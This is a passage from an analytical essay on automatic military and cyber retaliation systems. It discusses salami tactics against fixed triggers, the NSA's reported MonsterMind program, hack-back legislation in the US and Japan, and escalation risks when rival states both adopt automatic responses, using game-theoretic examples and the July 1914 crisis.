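Even so, automatic defences could commit their owner to a wider fight. A battery that protects an ally may fire before its owner's government has decided to join the war, and the attacker may then treat that government as an enemy. It may also misidentify its target. Leys notes that American Patriot missile-defence batteries, whose operators had been trained to trust the software, were involved in friendly-fire incidents during the Iraq War. In a crisis, a battery could make the same mistake and shoot down a foreign aircraft.

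An adversary may also be unable to tell a defensive system from an offensive one. Sacks cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who called the world "doubly dangerous" when states cannot make this distinction and attacking first brings an advantage. Secrecy about autonomous weapons makes the distinction harder. A country that installs automatic interceptors might therefore lead its adversary to prepare the attack they were meant to stop.

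An encounter between machines is less likely to escalate. In another of Leys's scenarios, an autonomous American aircraft rams a Chinese drone that has flown too close to a piloted F-35 fighter. Each side accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols, but neither has a dead pilot to avenge. Leys suggests that such crises may become more common but less dangerous. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about Lin-Greenberg's later book, describes a similar pattern, in which leaders with drones use force in more situations but are less likely to retaliate when they lose one.

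The danger is greater when an automatic defence fires at people. According to MIT, NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. A defence programmed to fire on every intruder would have fired on the jets too, and Russia would then have had to decide how to respond to the deaths of its pilots.

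## How can an adversary get around a fixed trigger?

A defence that fires on every intruder is hard to get past gradually, but few governments would let such a sensitive trigger start a war. They would set the threshold higher, at an invasion or a nuclear explosion, and an adversary could then take what it wanted in steps too small to set off the trigger. *The Art of Commitment* illustrates this method, called salami tactics, with a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, going a little deeper whenever his parents stop to consider whether anything has changed. Soon he is swimming, and they are only telling him not to go out of sight.

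Schelling thought that every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, usually an unclear one. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, for example. An adversary can therefore test a commitment with an act it can disown. It can, for instance, stop a convoy or fly over a border, then call this a mistake if it meets resistance or do more of the same if nobody resists.

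In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) models when a defender will tolerate such losses. The defender retaliates only if the harm it would suffer by doing so is less than the chance of reversing the loss multiplied by the value of everything it expects to save, including what the intruder might take later. Suppose the intruder has taken a slice worth 1, and retaliation has an even chance of recovering it. A defender that expects to lose nothing more will accept at most 0.5 in harm to retaliate, while one that expects to lose nine more slices of the same size will accept up to 5. The intruder therefore has good reason to insist that each slice is the last. Even the defender that expects to lose nine more won't retaliate if that means a war that does it 100 in harm.

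### Taking land without a war

The political scientist Dan Altman has collected data on how states take territory from each other. His paper *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) compares their methods to an armed robber's. The robber can shoot a man and take his wallet, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back, which is a fait accompli. According to Maass, Altman found that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat.

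Seizing islands has been especially safe. By 2018 Altman had counted 36 such seizures since 1918, and only one, in the Falklands, had led to war. Over that period, no third country had fired a shot to defend the victim.

Intruders also tend to choose places where the defender's threat is unclear. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 were in a grey area, meaning an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that intruders have increasingly picked places with few people and no garrison. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, reports that he has data on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. The fait accompli has become the main method of conquest,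 although miscalculated ones have started many of the wars since 1945.

Countries also have something to dispute where borders are unclear, so the two-thirds figure does not prove that grey areas attract seizures. War on the Rocks notes that most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. They are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would try to seize a capital city. But no sensible owner would program a machine to start a ruinous war over an empty island, so the cases are a good guide to what an automatic threat of war would leave exposed.

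### What a machine has to measure

People can make threats without stating the exact trigger. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote an American envoy's warning that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort". A conventional computer program would need a trigger that sensors or inspectors can report, such as a weight of enriched uranium, and Iran could stop a kilogram short of it. A modern AI model could apply the envoy's phrase as it stands, but an adversary that wanted to comply would not know where to stop.

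A measurable trigger can leave gaps in quantity, place, type of actor, type of force and attribution that an adversary can exploit. The owner can close each gap with a stricter rule, but that rule also covers events that nobody meant as an attack.

| Gap | Example | Stricter rule | What else the stricter rule would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Russia has gradually moved border fences in Georgia | Any movement across the line | A lost patrol |
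| Place | China has built on disputed reefs in the South China Sea | Any activity on a disputed reef | Routine work by a country that thinks it owns the reef |
| Type of actor | Rebels took Baton Rouge from Spain before the United States annexed Florida | Any armed group | Smugglers, or a purely local uprising |
| Type of force | President Truman stopped supplies to the French army in 1945 | Any interruption of supplies | A storm or a strike |
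| Attribution | Troops without insignia seized Crimea in 2014 | Any force coming from the suspected country | A third party operating from there |

Truman got around an explicit threat. French troops had occupied a province in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. In Schelling's account, Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army, which depended on American supplies, would get no more until it withdrew, and it did. A machine programmed to respond to an attack on the French troops would not have been triggered, because there was no attack.

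In October 1962 President Kennedy used a stricter rule to avoid having to establish who ordered an attack. He announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. Radar can show where a missile came from much more easily than who ordered its launch. But the rule would also have applied to a launch that Soviet leaders had not ordered, and Schelling thought that simply announcing it made a full-scale war over a single explosion somewhat more likely.

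The best triggers are events that rarely happen by accident. If a country puts a staffed post on an empty island, an intruder has to attack or remove someone to take the island, which is a much clearer signal than a boat landing on a beach. For similar reasons, Altman thinks tripwire forces are often the best tool against faits accomplis, and that Japan's lack of one on the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, is a serious weakness. But he warns that China might occupy islands in the Spratlys while bad weather keeps their garrisons away. An intruder could also leave the post alone and settle on the next island.

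### Probing a rule that never changes

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time. If a machine ignored ten vehicles crossing the border yesterday, it will ignore ten tomorrow unless its owner has changed the software, whereas a human commander might lose patience. An adversary can therefore keep repeating whatever has already proved safe. Searching for the exact limit by sending one more vehicle each day would be foolish if going too far meant a nuclear war, but the adversary doesn't need to search if the owner has published the trigger to make the threat believable.

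A machine has one advantage over people here, because excuses do not affect its response. Schelling's intruder relies on being able to apologise and withdraw, but that is no use once a machine has fired. An adversary unsure of the limit should therefore stay well below it.

India's raids into Pakistani-controlled Kashmir in September 2016 show how a state can plan an operation around a declared threat. Pakistan had threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons first, even against a limited conventional offensive. After militants attacked an Indian army camp at Uri, India struck militant camps across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The Indian general who announced the raids said India had no plans to continue them. South Asian Voices judges that the raids were far smaller than the offensive Pakistan had warned against, so India had knowingly crossed Pakistan's threshold for using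 force but stayed below its nuclear threshold.

Small steps do not always succeed, according to the same review. When India discovered Pakistani troops on its side of the Line of Control at Kargil in 1999, it started fighting at once, and Pakistan eventually lost what it had taken. Pakistan's gamble failed because India was willing to fight a limited war over a small piece of land. India kept the fighting to that sector and did not cross the line itself.

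Rules of engagement can also show an intruder what is safe. In September 2025 NATO forces shot down Russian drones over Poland, but later that month they did not try to shoot down three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonian airspace. Whether or not Russia meant the flight as a test, it may have concluded that having pilots aboard gives some protection. If NATO wrote that distinction into an automatic defence, Russia could rely on it. War on the Rocks describes repeated North Korean probes designed to stay below the red lines of the US-South Korean alliance. RAND has described how Russia, China and Iran stretch American thresholds with measures short of war.

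### Ten steps worth one

Suppose the prize in the basic game, worth 10, is a strip of border land, and the attacker takes it in ten steps worth 1 each. A machine that fires only when someone seizes land worth 2 or more at once will never fire. The attacker gets all 10, just as it would have without the machine.

The owner could program the machine to add up the steps and fire when the total reaches 2. An attacker who knew this would stop after the first step. But the machine would have to recognise separate incidents as parts of one campaign, and the owner would have to decide when to reset the total. If it were never reset, a few mistakes spread over several years could bring it to 2 and start a war.

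Lowering the trigger to 1 catches every step, but it also catches accidents and exercises that stray over the border. If there are 50 of these each year, the machine would probably start a war within a week or two.

Schelling suggested that a country that cannot have fully reliable tripwires might get a similar effect from "an occasional booby trap placed at random". An intruder who gains 1 from a step and would lose 100 in a war should hold back once the chance of a response is above 1 in 101, so a trigger that fires in 1 per cent of incidents is just enough to deter this intruder. The same trigger also deters smaller steps, because an intruder with less to gain will accept less risk.

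The trouble is that the random trigger cannot tell an intruder from a lost patrol.

| Innocent incidents per year | Chance of an unwanted war in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

With 50 innocent incidents a year, the defender faces about a 40 per cent chance of an unwanted war, in which it would lose 100, to protect land worth 10. Even if it would otherwise lose all the land, the random trigger is worth having only if the chance of such a war stays below 10 per cent. That allows about ten innocent incidents in the machine's working life.

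Once the neighbouring country knew about the trigger, it would keep its patrols and exercises away from the border, so the number of incidents would probably fall. But even if it fell from 50 a year to one a year, the machine would stay within that limit for only about ten years.

### Milder responses and human judges

The response could instead be proportionate to the intrusion. Schelling mentions tanks used for riot control, whose machine guns are too deadly to be a credible threat against people who climb on them. A mildly electrified bumper works better, because it is automatic and shocking the wrong person would not be a serious concern.

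Suppose a border machine destroys the vehicles that cross. The intruder loses 2, which is enough to deter a step worth 1. If the defender loses 0.1 in compensation and bad feeling for each mistake, 50 mistakes a year add up to a loss of 5. That is still a large loss for land worth 10, but it is far better than a 40 per cent chance of war, provided that the other side doesn't hit back.

The mild threat cannot deter an adversary who values a step at more than 2. The owner could add harsher responses to larger intrusions, but the harshest would again be a threat of ruin, and an adversary could stay below the level that triggers it. A government would also usually be willing to order a mild response itself, since doing so would cause it little harm, so automating the response adds less credibility and mainly makes it faster.

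Maass recommends less drastic punishments, such as sanctions, cyber operations or taking something elsewhere in return, and above all denial, so that the intruder can't take the slice quickly. Maass (2025) also applies the logic of denial to legal responses to aggression short of war. Their emphasis differs, since Altman prefers tripwires, but neither Maass nor Altman thinks a clearly stated threat is enough.

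The other way to avoid firing on lost patrols is to have a person judge whether an intrusion was deliberate. An officer can telephone the other side, check the weather, and find out whether earlier patrols got lost in the same place. But if a finding of "deliberate" automatically starts a war, the officer has a strong reason to call the intrusion an accident. The intruder will supply a plausible excuse, and the defender will want to believe it. The officer therefore faces the same choice between −1 and −100 when deciding whether the intrusion was deliberate. It would be easier for the officer to judge honestly if the finding led only to the loss of a few vehicles.

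### Someone who wants the war

All these calculations assume that whoever sets off the machine will suffer for it. A third party that would benefit from a war between two rivals lacks that reason to hold back. Strategists call this a catalytic war. The third party could fake missile tracks or stage a real intrusion in the right place, with the right equipment.

A low trigger makes this easier, because the intrusion can be small. If the trigger fires every time, one staged incident is enough. The random trigger in the example would have an even chance of firing at least once in 69 staged incidents, which a third party could hide among the innocent ones. A rule like Kennedy's, which depends only on where an attack came from, makes this easier still for anyone who can get control of a weapon there. A person deciding how to respond could at least ask who stood to gain.

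The third party could be an ally. Chiang Kai-shek drew the United States into the defence of Quemoy by putting his troops there, but Washington still had to decide what to do if China attacked. A government protected by an ally's automatic system could provoke its neighbour into crossing the line that triggers the system, bringing the ally into the conflict without a further decision.

An officer on the intruding side could even set off a war that neither government had chosen. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that states often seize small places to be seen seizing them, and that officers' career ambitions are often the cause. Such an officer may want only a minor success that his superiors will notice, but if he misjudges the trigger, the automatic response could start a war.

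## Would automatic cyber retaliation deter attackers?

A cyberattack can do its damage before anyone notices it, so an automatic response seems more natural on a computer network than in a nuclear war. The defender could block hostile traffic at the edge of its own network, disable the machine that sent it, or punish the government or gang behind the attack. According to Lawfare, many organisations lawfully monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic, whereas "hack back" typically means acting on someone else's network. Disabling the sender's machine is therefore hack-back, and so is punishing the attacker by computer.

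Among automatic responses to a cyberattack, only punishment depends on a threat. Blocking stops an attack whether or not the attacker expected it, and disabling a machine stops its traffic even if its user never feared losing it. Defenders also have little reason to hesitate before blocking, because someone whose innocent message is blocked can usually send it again. Automating the blocking therefore only makes it faster, as with the Phalanx gun.

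### MonsterMind

The best-documented plan for automatic cyber retaliation is MonsterMind, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked many of the agency's secrets in 2013, described it in a *Wired* interview. According to *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World* (Bamford, 2014), the software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated a known or suspected foreign attack. It would block the attack, as other programs had done for decades, and then counterattack without human involvement.

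Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries, and that the NSA would have to intercept virtually all private communications coming into the United States.

Public evidence about the program is still thin, and the NSA declined to comment. In *Wired*, Bamford wrote that the program was in the works, and Zetter (2014) called the details scant. PBS News Hour's *Snowden supporters fear Americans will lose interest*, however, described a program that the government "ran".

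Slides that *Der Spiegel* published in January 2015 confirm that the NSA had something like the defensive half of MonsterMind. The NSA's *TUTELAGE 411* (2015) describes a system that, according to the ACLU's *Tutelage* (2016), helps detect and mitigate attacks on Defense Department networks. The NSA slides report 794 "operational effects" against 28 categories of threat, grouped under seven capabilities that include blocking traffic, redirecting it, and secretly slowing an attacker's connection to gain time. None of the seven is a counter-strike, so the claim that MonsterMind would strike back still seems to rest on Snowden's word.

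Even if Snowden was right about MonsterMind, it was a poor deterrent. It was secret, so no attacker could have feared it. And in the example he gave, it would have hit the machine that appeared to send the attack, which may have nothing to do with the people who ordered it.

### A strike on the wrong country

Snowden's example was an attack from China that seems to come from Russia, so that the United States shoots back at a Russian hospital. It could happen like this:

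1. Hackers in China take control of a computer in a Russian hospital, and the hospital doesn't notice.
2. They use it to attack an American network. The traffic really does arrive from Russia, so checking its address only confirms the mistake.
3. The American program recognises the pattern and blocks the traffic. The attack has now failed.
4. The program strikes the hospital's computer. If the damage spreads through the hospital's network, doctors may lose access to patients' records.
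5. Russian investigators discover an American attack on a hospital. Washington can say that the hospital's computer attacked first, but proving it might mean revealing how the NSA monitors traffic.
6. The hackers have lost one borrowed computer, and they move to another.

The counter-strike does almost no harm to the attackers, so it cannot deter them even if it is certain. If they wanted to provoke a quarrel between the United States and Russia, it helps them do so.

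A human analyst might also blame Russia at first. But the attack ended at the third step, so the analyst could take a week to investigate without leaving the network exposed. The case for an instant counter-strike is stronger when blocking fails, or when the hospital's computer is also attacking others who cannot defend themselves. Even then, the purpose would be to stop the traffic, and calling the hospital or its internet provider might do that with less risk.

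### Why a commitment is hard to make

To punish the right culprit, a defender must work out who was behind an attack, a task called attribution. The tools and machines used can point to the wrong party. *NSA Secretly Hijacked Existing Malware to Spy on N. Korea, Others* reports that *Der Spiegel*'s documents show the NSA took over other organisations' hacks for its own purposes. A list of leaked documents kept by the EFF, a digital rights group, includes one on an NSA implant for controlling the computers of unknown third parties. Other capable agencies could presumably do the same.

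Better evidence often comes from spying on the suspect. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures more than three weeks after the company discovered it. Schneier (2015), in *New NSA Documents on Offensive Cyberoperations*, noted a *New York Times* report that the NSA had penetrated North Korea's networks and supplied evidence for the accusation. An automatic system could not count on having access to the right network, or on getting evidence from it within seconds.

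A prepared counter-attack has a similar weakness. A missile still works after the enemy has seen it, but a cyberattack usually depends on a hidden way into the target's computers. The enemy can close that opening on discovering it, or close it unknowingly with an ordinary software update. The defender may also lose a source of intelligence by retaliating. After the Sony hack, American officials could have weighed the value of hitting North Korea against the value of continuing to watch it, but a program with a fixed rule would use up the access whenever its trigger was met.

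The damage from a cyber counter-attack is also hard to predict, so a government can hardly promise that its retaliation will be proportionate. Snowden told Bamford that in 2012 NSA hackers trying to install spying software in a core router at a large Syrian internet provider wrecked it by mistake, and Syria lost its internet connection. In 2017 the NotPetya attack on Ukraine, which Western governments attributed to Russia, spread around the world and paralysed companies in Russia itself.

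These problems make an attacker less likely to suffer retaliation, however determined the defender is. Suppose a cyber counter-attack would leave the attacker with −20, instead of the −100 of nuclear retaliation in the basic game. An attacker with 10 to gain then holds back only if the chance of being hit is above one in three. If the defender always blames someone but is right only 60 per cent of the time, and its hidden access works half the time, that chance is 30 per cent, so the attacker goes ahead. The defender would also strike an innocent party after one attack in five.

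Correct attribution in 70 per cent of cases would raise the chance of retaliation to 35 per cent, which is just enough to deter. Automation would not improve attribution and might make it worse, because it leaves less time to investigate.

### The case for hitting back

The best arguments for hack-back start from the weakness of the present system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) reports that American consumers lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and attributes this partly to a lack of meaningful consequences for the criminals. Gangs have little reason to stop when they can try again every day from countries that won't arrest them.

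But persistent attackers also give a government an ordinary reason to retaliate. Suppose a counter-attack sets the defender back 2 units in risk and lost intelligence, and each new attack sets it back 10. Retaliation is then worthwhile if it has a better than one-in-five chance of preventing a single later attack. Because retaliating does the government only modest harm, rather than ruining it as in the basic game, the government does not need a machine to make its threat believable.

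Speed is a good reason to automate blocking, and sometimes to automate disabling a machine that is still doing damage, but it is a weak reason to automate punishment, which can hurt the attacker just as much a month later. Punishment can also take forms other than a cyberattack. Lind, an official in the White House's cyber office, told European officials, "We don't have to cyber them because they've cybered us," according to The Record, though Lind wants the United States to impose severe consequences on attackers more often and more routinely.

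### Who may authorise a response?

American law generally forbids a company to break into someone else's computer, even to pursue a thief. Members of the House of Representatives tried to loosen this rule with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills of 2017 and 2019. The first would have allowed a hacked company to leave its own network to retrieve or destroy its stolen files, and to plant digital beacons to trace them, according to Nextgov's *House Bill Would Allow Companies to Hack Back* (2017). The company could not take revenge by stealing or destroying the hackers' files.

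The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have given hacking victims a defence to prosecution for hacking back. In effect, a company would decide for itself whether to act and justify its decision later if prosecutors objected. An earlier draft required the company first to tell an FBI-led task force whom it meant to target and how it would protect computers that the attacker had only passed through. The 2017 version let companies submit their plans to the FBI for advice. Stanford CIS pointed out that this might make the United States responsible for private hacking under international law.

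Congress passed neither bill. In *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work?*, Parker (2022) found the proposal too open-ended and argued that federal law enforcement should approve each operation, a requirement that would rule out an instant response.

Japan has gone further than the American bills, but has given the power to the state. Its parliament passed an active cyber defence law on 16 May 2025. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*, the military can enter and disable foreign servers used to stage attacks. The authorities identify these servers from internet addresses and traffic patterns, without reading the content of messages.

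Japan's way of detecting attacks is close to the one planned for MonsterMind, but in Japan people decide how to respond. Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions* reports that an independent panel must give approval before a server is neutralised. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* adds that the authorities may act only when necessary to prevent or limit a serious incident. The Daily Perspective's *Japan's October Cyber Offensive* (2026) reported that operations were planned to start on 1 October 2026. The law lets Japan disable an attacker's equipment, which is denial, but does not commit Japan to punishing anyone.

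In a March 2026 strategy, the Trump administration promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. Officials quickly denied that this meant allowing companies to hack back, and WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) concluded that the rules for companies acting alone had not changed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* listed unresolved questions, including who would approve targets and whether companies would be protected from liability.

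Under the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (12 August 2026), vetted companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by entering a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.

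| Arrangement | Who authorises action? | What may they do? | Is any response automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonsterMind, as Snowden described it | Nobody, once the program is running | Block an attack and fire back | Yes |
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills (not passed) | The hacked company | Trace attackers, and recover or destroy its own stolen files | The bills did not call for one |
| Japan's 2025 law | An independent panel | Disable hostile servers | No, neutralisation needs prior approval |
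| American memorandum of August 2026 | Two federal directors, in writing | Spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups | No |

The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. But a group counts as independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so doubt about its government ties favours action. In Russia, the line between criminal hackers and the government is difficult to draw (DiMolfetta, 2026, *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*). Moscow could therefore see an operation that Washington considers law enforcement as an attack on people who work for the Russian government.

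Companies may also decline to take part. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at the firms large enough to matter to avoid operations whose legal and practical risks are so poorly defined. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reports that in October the government was still setting up the programme and had not decided how to pay or protect participants.

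### Do AI-run attacks change the argument?

AI has made cyberattacks faster and easier to repeat. Just Security (2026) reports that leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60 per cent by late that autumn. Newer models are better still. If an AI agent can break into a network while its defenders are asleep, another agent may have to stop it without human involvement.

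The White House did not use this argument to justify its August memorandum. In its published reasons, it cited fraud, poor coordination and the lack of consequences, and did not mention AI-run attacks. The memorandum calls for automation to streamline the programme but still requires written approval.

Jack Shanahan, who rejected the idea of an American Dead Hand in 2019, told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI defences would now face AI attacks. He also said people would be "crazy" to trust AI agents to operate without human oversight. He based this partly on the limitations of models at the time, and that part of his warning is now somewhat weaker. But attacks are still difficult to attribute. A better model could examine the evidence faster than human investigators, but an attacker could use one to plant more convincing false evidence.

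### Has cyber retaliation deterred anyone?

It is hard to tell whether automatic cyber retaliation would deter attackers, because deterred attacks can't be observed and governments often retaliate in secret or combine cyber operations with sanctions and criminal charges. After the Sony hack, the United States publicly blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions, but in 2017 it blamed North Korea again, for the WannaCry ransomware that disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world. Accusations and sanctions evidently did not end North Korean hacking, but the case provides little evidence about whether a cyber counter-attack would have, since the United States never acknowledged making one.

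Espionage may be especially hard to deter. Chesney and Smeets's *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest* introduces a debate over whether states' hacking is better understood as a contest between intelligence services than as war. If it is, a threat to punish every intrusion is hard to believe, because the country making the threat is also hacking others. Snowden, for example, told Bamford that the NSA was hacking Chinese universities and hospitals.

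RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* suggests that using private companies to disrupt opponents might work against criminals but not against states. It also reports that the Justice Department identified an approval process for hack-back under President Obama, but companies were afraid to use it.

The directors of the new American programme must report on its progress by early February 2027. If fraud losses fall, they will still have to work out whether the remaining gangs fear retaliation or have lost their servers.

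## What happens when both sides bind themselves to automatic responses?

So far only one side has had a machine, although Kahn expected a rival to rush to build its own. Once both sides have automatic systems, those systems can start a war that neither government wants, even if every sensor and program works as designed.

### Chicken with two commitments

Suppose two states dispute an island. Each can either decide later whether to fight for it or bind itself now to fight, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

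| | B keeps its options open | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its options open** | Both get 0 | A gets −10, B gets +10 |
| **A binds itself** | A gets +10, B gets −10 | Both get −100 |

Each state wants to bind itself if the other has not, and to hold back if the other has. If neither can see the other's choice, the game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each binds itself 10 per cent of the time. The average payoff from binding is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Holding back also averages −1, because the other side takes the island 10 per cent of the time. Both states bind themselves and go to war 1 per cent of the time. In the basic game a commitment device made its owner 10 points better off, but here each side would be 1 point better off if no such devices existed.

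War becomes less likely as it becomes more destructive. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, each binds itself only 1 per cent of the time, and both do so once in 10,000 cases. A more valuable island has the opposite effect. If a side gains 20 by winning and loses 20 by yielding, and would still lose 100 in a war, each binds itself 20 per cent of the time and the chance of war rises to 4 per cent.

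The game changes if one side can see the other's move before choosing. Once B knows that A has bound itself, B must choose between −10 and −100, so it gives up the island. Going first is therefore worth 20 points more than going second, which gives each side a strong reason to hurry.

Rushing to install a machine first can leave even the winner worse off. Suppose that a year of testing would cut the chance that A's machine ever starts a war by mistake from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. A's expected payoff from going first would be 4.5 with the tests and −6.5 without them. But if B installs an equally untested machine while A is testing, A's expected payoff falls to −23.5. A will therefore skip the tests if it thinks B is about to skip them, although both would rather have no machines than win this race.

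Going first also works only if the news reaches the other side in time. Suppose each government plans to bind itself on a random day in the coming year, unless it learns that the other has already done so. The chance that both bind themselves is about 4 per cent if the news takes a week to arrive, and about 16 per cent if it takes a month. If both keep their machines secret, as the Soviet Union does in *Dr. Strangelove*, both are certain to bind themselves.

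### Which commitments collide?

Two commitments are incompatible if carrying out both means war, as when each side threatens to fight unless the other yields. The machine in the basic game, however, strikes only if struck, so two such machines could face each other indefinitely without firing.

The table shows what happens when both sides have troops on the island and neither machine makes a mistake.

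| A's rule | B's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strike only if struck | Strike only if struck | Peace |
| Strike only if struck | Strike at noon unless A has left the island | Peace if A leaves, war if it stays |
| Strike at noon unless B has left | Strike at noon unless A has left | War, unless both leave |
| Strike any foreign force that lands on our territory | The same, and both states claim the island | War at the next landing |

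When both machines have a noon deadline, one side cannot prevent an attack by backing down alone. If A's leaders withdraw their troops at the last minute, B's machine does not attack, but A's own machine does, because B's troops are still there.

The last pair is more worrying because each government could honestly call its rule defensive. The rules conflict only because the two states disagree about where the border is, as states often do.

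### An alert loop

Automatic responses that stop short of firing can also combine badly. Suppose A's system raises its alert level whenever B disperses its missile launchers, because dispersed launchers are harder to destroy and B might be preparing to attack. B's system disperses launchers whenever A raises its alert, because launchers in their garrisons are easy targets. Nothing happens while both sides are calm, but a small disturbance can start a loop:

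1. A flood forces B to move a few launchers out of their garrison.
2. A's system detects the movement and raises the alert by one level.
3. B's system detects the higher alert and disperses more launchers.
4. A's system raises the alert again.

Better sensors would not stop this, because both systems are responding correctly to real events. If A's machines are allowed to fire on warning at the highest alert level, a flood has brought the two countries close to war.

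Whether the loop dies out depends on how strongly the two systems respond. If each answers with a move 80 per cent as large as the one it detects, every full round is 64 per cent as large as the last, and the loop soon fades. If A answers with 90 per cent and B with 120 per cent, every round is 8 per cent larger than the last, and the moves double in size in about nine rounds. A's engineers may have chosen 90 per cent to be safe, but they cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing B's rule. Both rules also need a condition for standing down that does not require the other side to go first.

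### How errors combine

A retaliation device that fires by mistake will set off a rival device that is working correctly. Suppose each side's device has a 1 per cent chance each year of firing when nobody has attacked. The chance of avoiding war for a year is 0.99 × 0.99. Over 30 years it is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 per cent, which leaves about a 45 per cent chance of war.

| Linked devices and their yearly error rates | Chance of war within 30 years |
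|---|---|
| Two at 1% | 45% |
| One at 1%, one at 0.1% | 28% |
| Two at 0.1% | 6% |
| Three at 1% | 60% |

A country that makes its own device ten times safer still faces a 28 per cent chance of war if its rival's device stays the same. Even a perfect device would lower that chance only to 26 per cent. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's device to be reliable.

These figures assume that the two devices make mistakes independently. If the same events caused errors in both, the chance of war would be lower, falling to 26 per cent if they shared every error. Replacing one device with people could reduce the risk further, because people might accept that a strike was a mistake. If people did not retaliate after half of all mistaken strikes, and the remaining device had a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of war over 30 years would be 14 per cent.

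### Did timetables start the First World War?

July 1914 is the standard example of military plans triggering one another. After the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and about a week later most of Europe's great powers were at war. *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* (Herwig, 2011) quotes David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, who later wrote that the nations had "slithered over the brink". Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, blamed a political and military "doomsday machine".

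The case for this view starts with the German war plan. Germany expected to fight France and Russia, and planned to defeat France while Russia was still slowly mobilising its army. The plan would fail if Germany waited while Russia prepared. It also called for an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège at the very start, which is one reason mobilisation meant war for Germany.

The political scientist Van Evera (1984) argues that most European leaders believed mobilising one to three days ahead of an enemy would matter. General Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. On 30 July the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told Austria-Hungary that every hour of delay made the situation worse. Many officials also thought they could briefly hide their first preparations, which gave them the same reason to hurry as a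 player in chicken whose opponent gets the news late. Russia began preliminary measures on 25 and 26 July, mobilised against Austria-Hungary on the 29th and ordered general mobilisation on the 30th, and these steps spurred Germany and Austria-Hungary to mobilise. Van Evera acknowledges that he had to infer the leaders' motives because there is little direct evidence of them.

Marc Trachtenberg thought that American leaders knowingly used the risk of war over Cuba, and he also denies that European leaders lost control in 1914. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a round table on Pauly and McDermott's article, quotes his 1990 conclusion that there was "only an abdication of control". He argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to prevent the war and let events take their course. Other scholars dispute his reading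 of the crisis. Trachtenberg also objected that the theory of inadvertent war depended to an extraordinary degree on this one case.

Trachtenberg returned to the subject in an essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). Russia tried to keep its early measures secret, which suggests that its leaders knew they might provoke Germany. Bethmann thought Russia was bluffing until he learned on 29 July that it had mobilised against Austria-Hungary. He then changed course and, at 3 a.m. the next day, demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilisation then cut the diplomacy short, but he adds that the leaders had become interested in a settlement only because military preparations had made war a real danger.

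Herwig also rejects the idea of a slide into war. In each country a group of about five to ten people made the decision, and no treaty obliged any of them to fight. The tsar and the Kaiser both said no to war during the crisis, but their advisers persuaded them otherwise. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the collection by Jervis and colleagues, goes further, arguing that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one. If so, the order in which countries mobilised hardly matters.

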